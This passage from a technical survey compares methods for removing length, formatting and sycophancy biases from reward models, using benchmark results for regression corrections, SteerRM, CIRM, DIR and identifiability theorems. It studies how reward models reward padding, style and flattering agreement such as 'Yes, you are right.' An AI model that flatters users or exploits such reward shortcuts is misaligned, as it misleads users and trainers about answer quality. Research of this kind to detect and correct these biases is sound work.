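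The second assumption fails when longer answers tend to be better. With the labels from the worked example (W = 1 for a correct answer, Z = 1 for a long one, β = 0.8) and a reward of W + 0.5Z, long answers have an average reward of 1.4 and short ones 0.1. A regression on length alone therefore subtracts 1.3 from every long answer, although only 0.5 of that is bias. A regression on both length and correctness gives the correct value of 0.5.

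| Answer | Share | Reward | Corrected for length alone | Corrected with correctness in the regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 45% | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Incorrect, short | 45% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, short | 5% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Incorrect, long | 5% | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0 |

The last column shows the simplest correction that meets the within-class goal. It requires answers with labels that cover all aspects of quality. If the labels record only correctness, and long correct answers are also clearer than short correct ones, the estimated effect of length again includes some quality.

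*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) uses a conditional regression of this kind to compare language models. As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it, a logistic regression predicts a judge's preference from the instruction, the model that wrote the answer and the difference in length from a reference answer. Setting that difference to zero gives the corrected win rate. The correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98. The regression uses the language model's identity as a proxy for quality. That works for ranking models, but a reward model has to score single answers, and one language model's answers vary a lot in quality.

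Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested the regression on length alone, along with a fixed penalty of 0.001 per character. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% |
| GRM | Fixed penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% |
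| GRM | Regression | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX | Fixed penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% |
| FsfairX | Regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |

In GRM, the regression removed nearly all reliance on style and lowered accuracy on normal pairs by 1.3 points. In FsfairX, it overcorrected, and the model came to prefer plain answers. Shinoda and colleagues count the drops in accuracy on easy pairs as a harmful trade-off, but GRM's drop is mostly the loss of an advantage it had gained by relying on style.

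RM-Bench also suits the regression because correct and incorrect answers in the same style have similar lengths (500 and 504 tokens for detailed mathematics answers). Ordinary answers suit it less well. When *Reward Bias Substitution* retested the regression on the four newer reward models, it left longer answers to the same prompt with lower rewards on AlpacaEval and higher rewards on GSM8K. In one case, GSM8K accuracy fell by 3.6 points. A curve fitted across prompts can mix the effect of length with differences between prompts, such as hard questions needing long answers.

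A fixed penalty can also harm the model during training. In the same paper, a penalty shortened a small Llama model's answers from 204 to 170 tokens, but its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty had pushed the model from one bias towards another.

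*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) applies a more recent version of the length correction inside reinforcement learning. It distinguishes a legitimate trend (long answers in its data were less often correct) from a residual trend, which it treats as bias. The paper measures the correction's strength relative to the average score gap of 0.256 between correct and incorrect answers. With a continuous reward, the language model's answers grew or shrank depending on this strength, so even a small error in the correction curve can change the length of the trained model's answers.

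### Suppressing style features

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) edits the reward model with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a representation as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the representation from the list. The autoencoder turns 4,096 numbers into 131,072 features, of which about 34 to 50 are active at a time in the edited layers. Single features often respond to something recognisable, such as bold text. If style and quality activate different features, an edit can suppress the style features without suppressing the quality features.

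The method has three steps:

1. A language model writes 500 answers in Markdown, then strips the formatting without changing the words.
2. Each feature gets a score that is high if it is more active in the Markdown versions and if this difference is stable across pairs. Sun and colleagues keep the ten features with the highest scores in the first ten layers.
3. When the reward model scores a new answer, they set these features to zero and pass on the rebuilt representation.

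Across six reward models, hard accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points, while easy accuracy fell by 5.1 and normal accuracy by 1.0. The gap between easy and hard accuracy shrank from 41.9 to 29.5 points, so most of the reliance on style remained. One reason is that the fitting pairs differ only in Markdown, while the styles in RM-Bench also differ in length.

The selected features are not purely stylistic. One responds to headings and code blocks, and its automatically generated description is software installation instructions. The effect of suppressing the features depends on the reward model. Sun and colleagues suppressed features they had found in one model, Skywork, in five others. In URM, which was built from Skywork, accuracy then depended little on style (72.7% on easy pairs, 72.6% on normal and 67.9% on hard), and accuracy on normal pairs fell by only 1.1 points. But Tulu's accuracy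 on normal pairs fell from 73.8% to 63.4%. Sun and colleagues suggest that Tulu uses some of these features to judge clarity or structure, which would make them part of quality.

They also argue that sparse features are necessary, because a simpler edit reduced average accuracy to between 48% and 60%. That edit is a subtraction, not a projection: it removes the average difference between Markdown and plain representations from every input. Subtracting the same vector everywhere leaves the differences between answers unchanged, so a linear readout would rank the answers as before. The drop in accuracy must therefore come from how later layers respond to the shifted representations, and it is weak evidence about how a projection would have performed.

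The method is limited to surface features because its autoencoder was trained on the base language model and reconstructs the reward model's representations well only in the first ten layers. On 200 mathematics and code pairs, adding polite phrases to the wrong answers lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing politeness features brought it back to 66.0%. The method may not work for sycophancy, since Vennemeyer and colleagues found that agreement with false claims and agreement with true ones were represented almost identically in the early layers of Qwen3-30B.

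### Fixing the values of selected neurons

Shinoda and colleagues' own method, CIRM, edits individual neurons. It uses five measures of style: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. On 500 examples, they compute the rank correlation between each measure and each neuron's activation at the end of the answer. For each measure, they take the neurons with the highest and lowest correlations and fix them at their median values. They choose how many neurons to fix by searching on the same examples, and end up fixing 1.7% of all neurons in GRM and 0.085% in FsfairX.

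The causal idea is to estimate the reward an answer would get if its style signals were held constant. The intervention is causal, but the neurons are selected using correlations across ordinary answers, so a neuron that detects useful detail can also be selected if detailed answers tend to be longer. A difference of means has the same problem, which the pairs in SteerRM largely avoid.

To look for side effects, Shinoda and colleagues split the pairs in RewardBench, an earlier benchmark, by whether the better answer was longer or shorter, and repeated this for the other four measures. A correction that merely reverses a bias gains accuracy on one half and loses it on the other. In FsfairX, the fixed penalty raised accuracy from 77.9% to 85.1% when the better answer was shorter and lowered it from 95.1% to 93.5% when it was longer. CIRM avoided this trade-off mainly because it changed both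 figures by only about 0.1 points. On RM-Bench, CIRM reduced the gap between easy and hard from 41.0 to 38.6 points in GRM but increased it from 38.6 to 39.9 in FsfairX.

They also used the reward models to choose the best and worst of five answers to each of 60,000 prompts, then trained language models on these choices. With Llama-3-8B, CIRM raised the length-controlled win rate from 37.5% to 41.9% for GRM and from 37.8% to 39.5% for FsfairX. The fixed penalty raised it to about 44% for both reward models but lowered the ordinary win rate, which CIRM raised. The FsfairX gain is hard to attribute to a weaker length bias, because the corrected model chose the longer answer slightly more often than before (63.4% against 63.2%).

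### Penalising information about length during training

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) retrains the reward model with a penalty called DIR. For each pair of a chosen and a rejected answer, DIR subtracts the rejected answer's representation from the chosen one's, and a small classifier predicts from the difference whether the chosen answer is longer. The penalty is the classifier's average log-probability for the true labels, minus its average for labels drawn from all pairs in the batch. With a perfect classifier, this is an upper bound on the mutual information between the difference and the label. Training alternates between improving the classifier and updating the reward model to lower the ranking loss plus λ times the penalty.

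The chosen answer always comes first, so every pair has the same task label. DIR therefore in effect encourages within-class independence, like the penalties for classifiers described earlier. If it fully succeeded, the reward model would be equally accurate whether the chosen answer was longer or shorter. The model could still favour longer answers to the extent that the raters did, so DIR relies on the raters' choices as a measure of quality.

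On RM-Bench, DIR reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.533 to 0.468, the lowest value among the methods compared. Length still accounts for 22% of the variance in reward, down from 28%. Some of the remaining correlation could be legitimate, since a detailed answer can be more useful than an equally correct summary. The correlation is also calculated across all prompts, so differences between subjects contribute to it.

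Most of it nevertheless looks like bias that DIR failed to remove. In the training data, chosen answers were 84 tokens shorter on average than rejected ones, so the raters' choices gave the model little reason to favour length. Nor can correctness explain much of the correlation. Among RM-Bench answers in the same style, the correct ones are only 5 to 15 tokens longer on average for code, and no longer than the incorrect ones in the other three subjects. A stronger penalty provides the most direct evidence:

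| Penalty weight λ | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.9% | 73.6% | 47.9% |
| 10 | 74.9% | 71.3% | 64.4% |

The gap between easy and hard fell from 41 to 10 points, and normal accuracy fell by only 2.3. Most of the reward model's remaining reliance on style was evidently unnecessary for judging content. Li and colleagues still prefer λ = 1, because λ = 10 greatly reduced accuracy on RewardBench. That benchmark doesn't hold style constant, so the drop could come from removing information about quality or from removing a stylistic shortcut.

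The correlation with length is also a poor guide to which correction is better. When Li and colleagues penalised length and sycophancy together, the correlation was higher than when they penalised length alone (0.445 against 0.424), but the gap between easy and hard was smaller (41 points against 44).

In the sycophancy test of DIR, "Yes, you are right." was added to answers in 40% of the training pairs, and to the chosen answer in 70% of those. The reward models were then tested with the phrase added to rejected answers. An ordinary reward model was right 82.6% of the time, and one trained with DIR was right 88.6% of the time. DIR can therefore reduce a reward model's bias toward an empty phrase, but the test didn't measure whether it preserves justified agreement with a user, which projection largely failed to do.

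DIR also helped in reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 66.2% over nine benchmarks after training with the DIR reward model, compared with 63.3% with a Skywork reward model and 61.4% with a fixed length penalty. Training the DIR reward model took 67 minutes instead of 50.

### When the data can identify the genuine factors

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) ask when it is possible to recover the factors behind genuine preferences. They assume that hidden factors, some genuine and some spurious, determine each text.

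Their first result covers a known bias Z and has three conditions:

- The text determines the hidden factors exactly.
- The genuine factors are independent of Z, and all the others are spurious.
- Any event that depends on the spurious factors has a different probability for at least two values of Z.

A model of this form that matches the distribution of texts for every value of Z then recovers the genuine factors, up to a reversible change of coordinates. The proof is by contradiction. The recovered factors must have the same distribution for every Z, but if they depended on a spurious factor, the third condition would make their distribution differ between two values of Z.

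As with Simai and colleagues' autoencoder, the independence condition is the weak point when the bias is length. Useful detail that depends on Z counts as spurious by definition. In the worked example, both coordinates depend on Z, so there are no genuine factors to recover. The theorem guarantees that the method removes the bias, but not that it preserves quality.

The second result doesn't require knowledge of Z. It uses several raters and assumes that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of hidden factors plus noise. If the texts and the raters' weights vary enough, the factors that all raters use can be identified from the data. These shared factors are the genuine ones if every rater uses every genuine factor and no spurious factor is used by all raters.

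This result is more promising for entangled biases because it allows genuine and spurious factors to be correlated. Separating length from detail would take at least one rater who values detail but is indifferent to length. If every rater likes long answers even slightly, length counts as genuine. Sycophancy would likewise take at least one rater who is indifferent to whether an answer agrees with the user. Disagreement among raters is not enough, because a rater who rewards agreement with the user and one who punishes it both use that factor.

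Ng and colleagues' experiments cover only known biases, and none concerns length. For sycophancy, they put "Yes, you are right." mostly before correct answers in training and varied this correlation in the test. Their method's lowest accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model, 54% for the penalty from *Beyond Reward Hacking* and 49% for random scores. If prompts with correct and incorrect user opinions were equally common, 80% of the training answers with the phrase were correct, compared with 40% of those without it. Correctness therefore depended on Z, so the theorem does not protect it, and something else must explain the improvement.

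### What each method requires

| Method | Data | Retraining | Access | What it treats as quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on length | Scores and lengths | None | Scores | Scoring better than other answers of the same length |
| Regression on length and quality | The same, plus quality labels | None | Scores | What the labels record |
| SteerRM | Pairs that differ only in style; a trained autoencoder | None | Activations in early layers | Everything outside the selected features |
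| CIRM | Style measures; examples with known preferences | None | Neuron activations | Everything outside the selected neurons |
| DIR | Preference pairs, each with a bias label | Whole reward model | Weights | What raters chose |
| Ng and colleagues, known bias | Preference pairs, with a bias label for each text | New encoder and reward model | Texts | Factors independent of the bias |
| Ng and colleagues, unknown bias | Separate ratings from several people | New encoder and reward model | Texts | Factors that every rater uses |

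A developer who sees only the reward model's scores can correct them only by regression. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answers, so adding correctness to the regression is easy and protects at least that part of quality. For open-ended requests, the quality labels come from the same raters whose preference for long answers may have caused the bias.

Pairs avoid this problem because the two versions have the same content, regardless of what raters think of it. SteerRM needs a fair number of pairs. With 100 instead of 500, the gain in Skywork's hard accuracy fell from 9.2 to 1.4 points. Formatting pairs are easy to produce because a program can strip Markdown. Pairs for length are harder because shortening an answer without losing content requires judging which words are padding.
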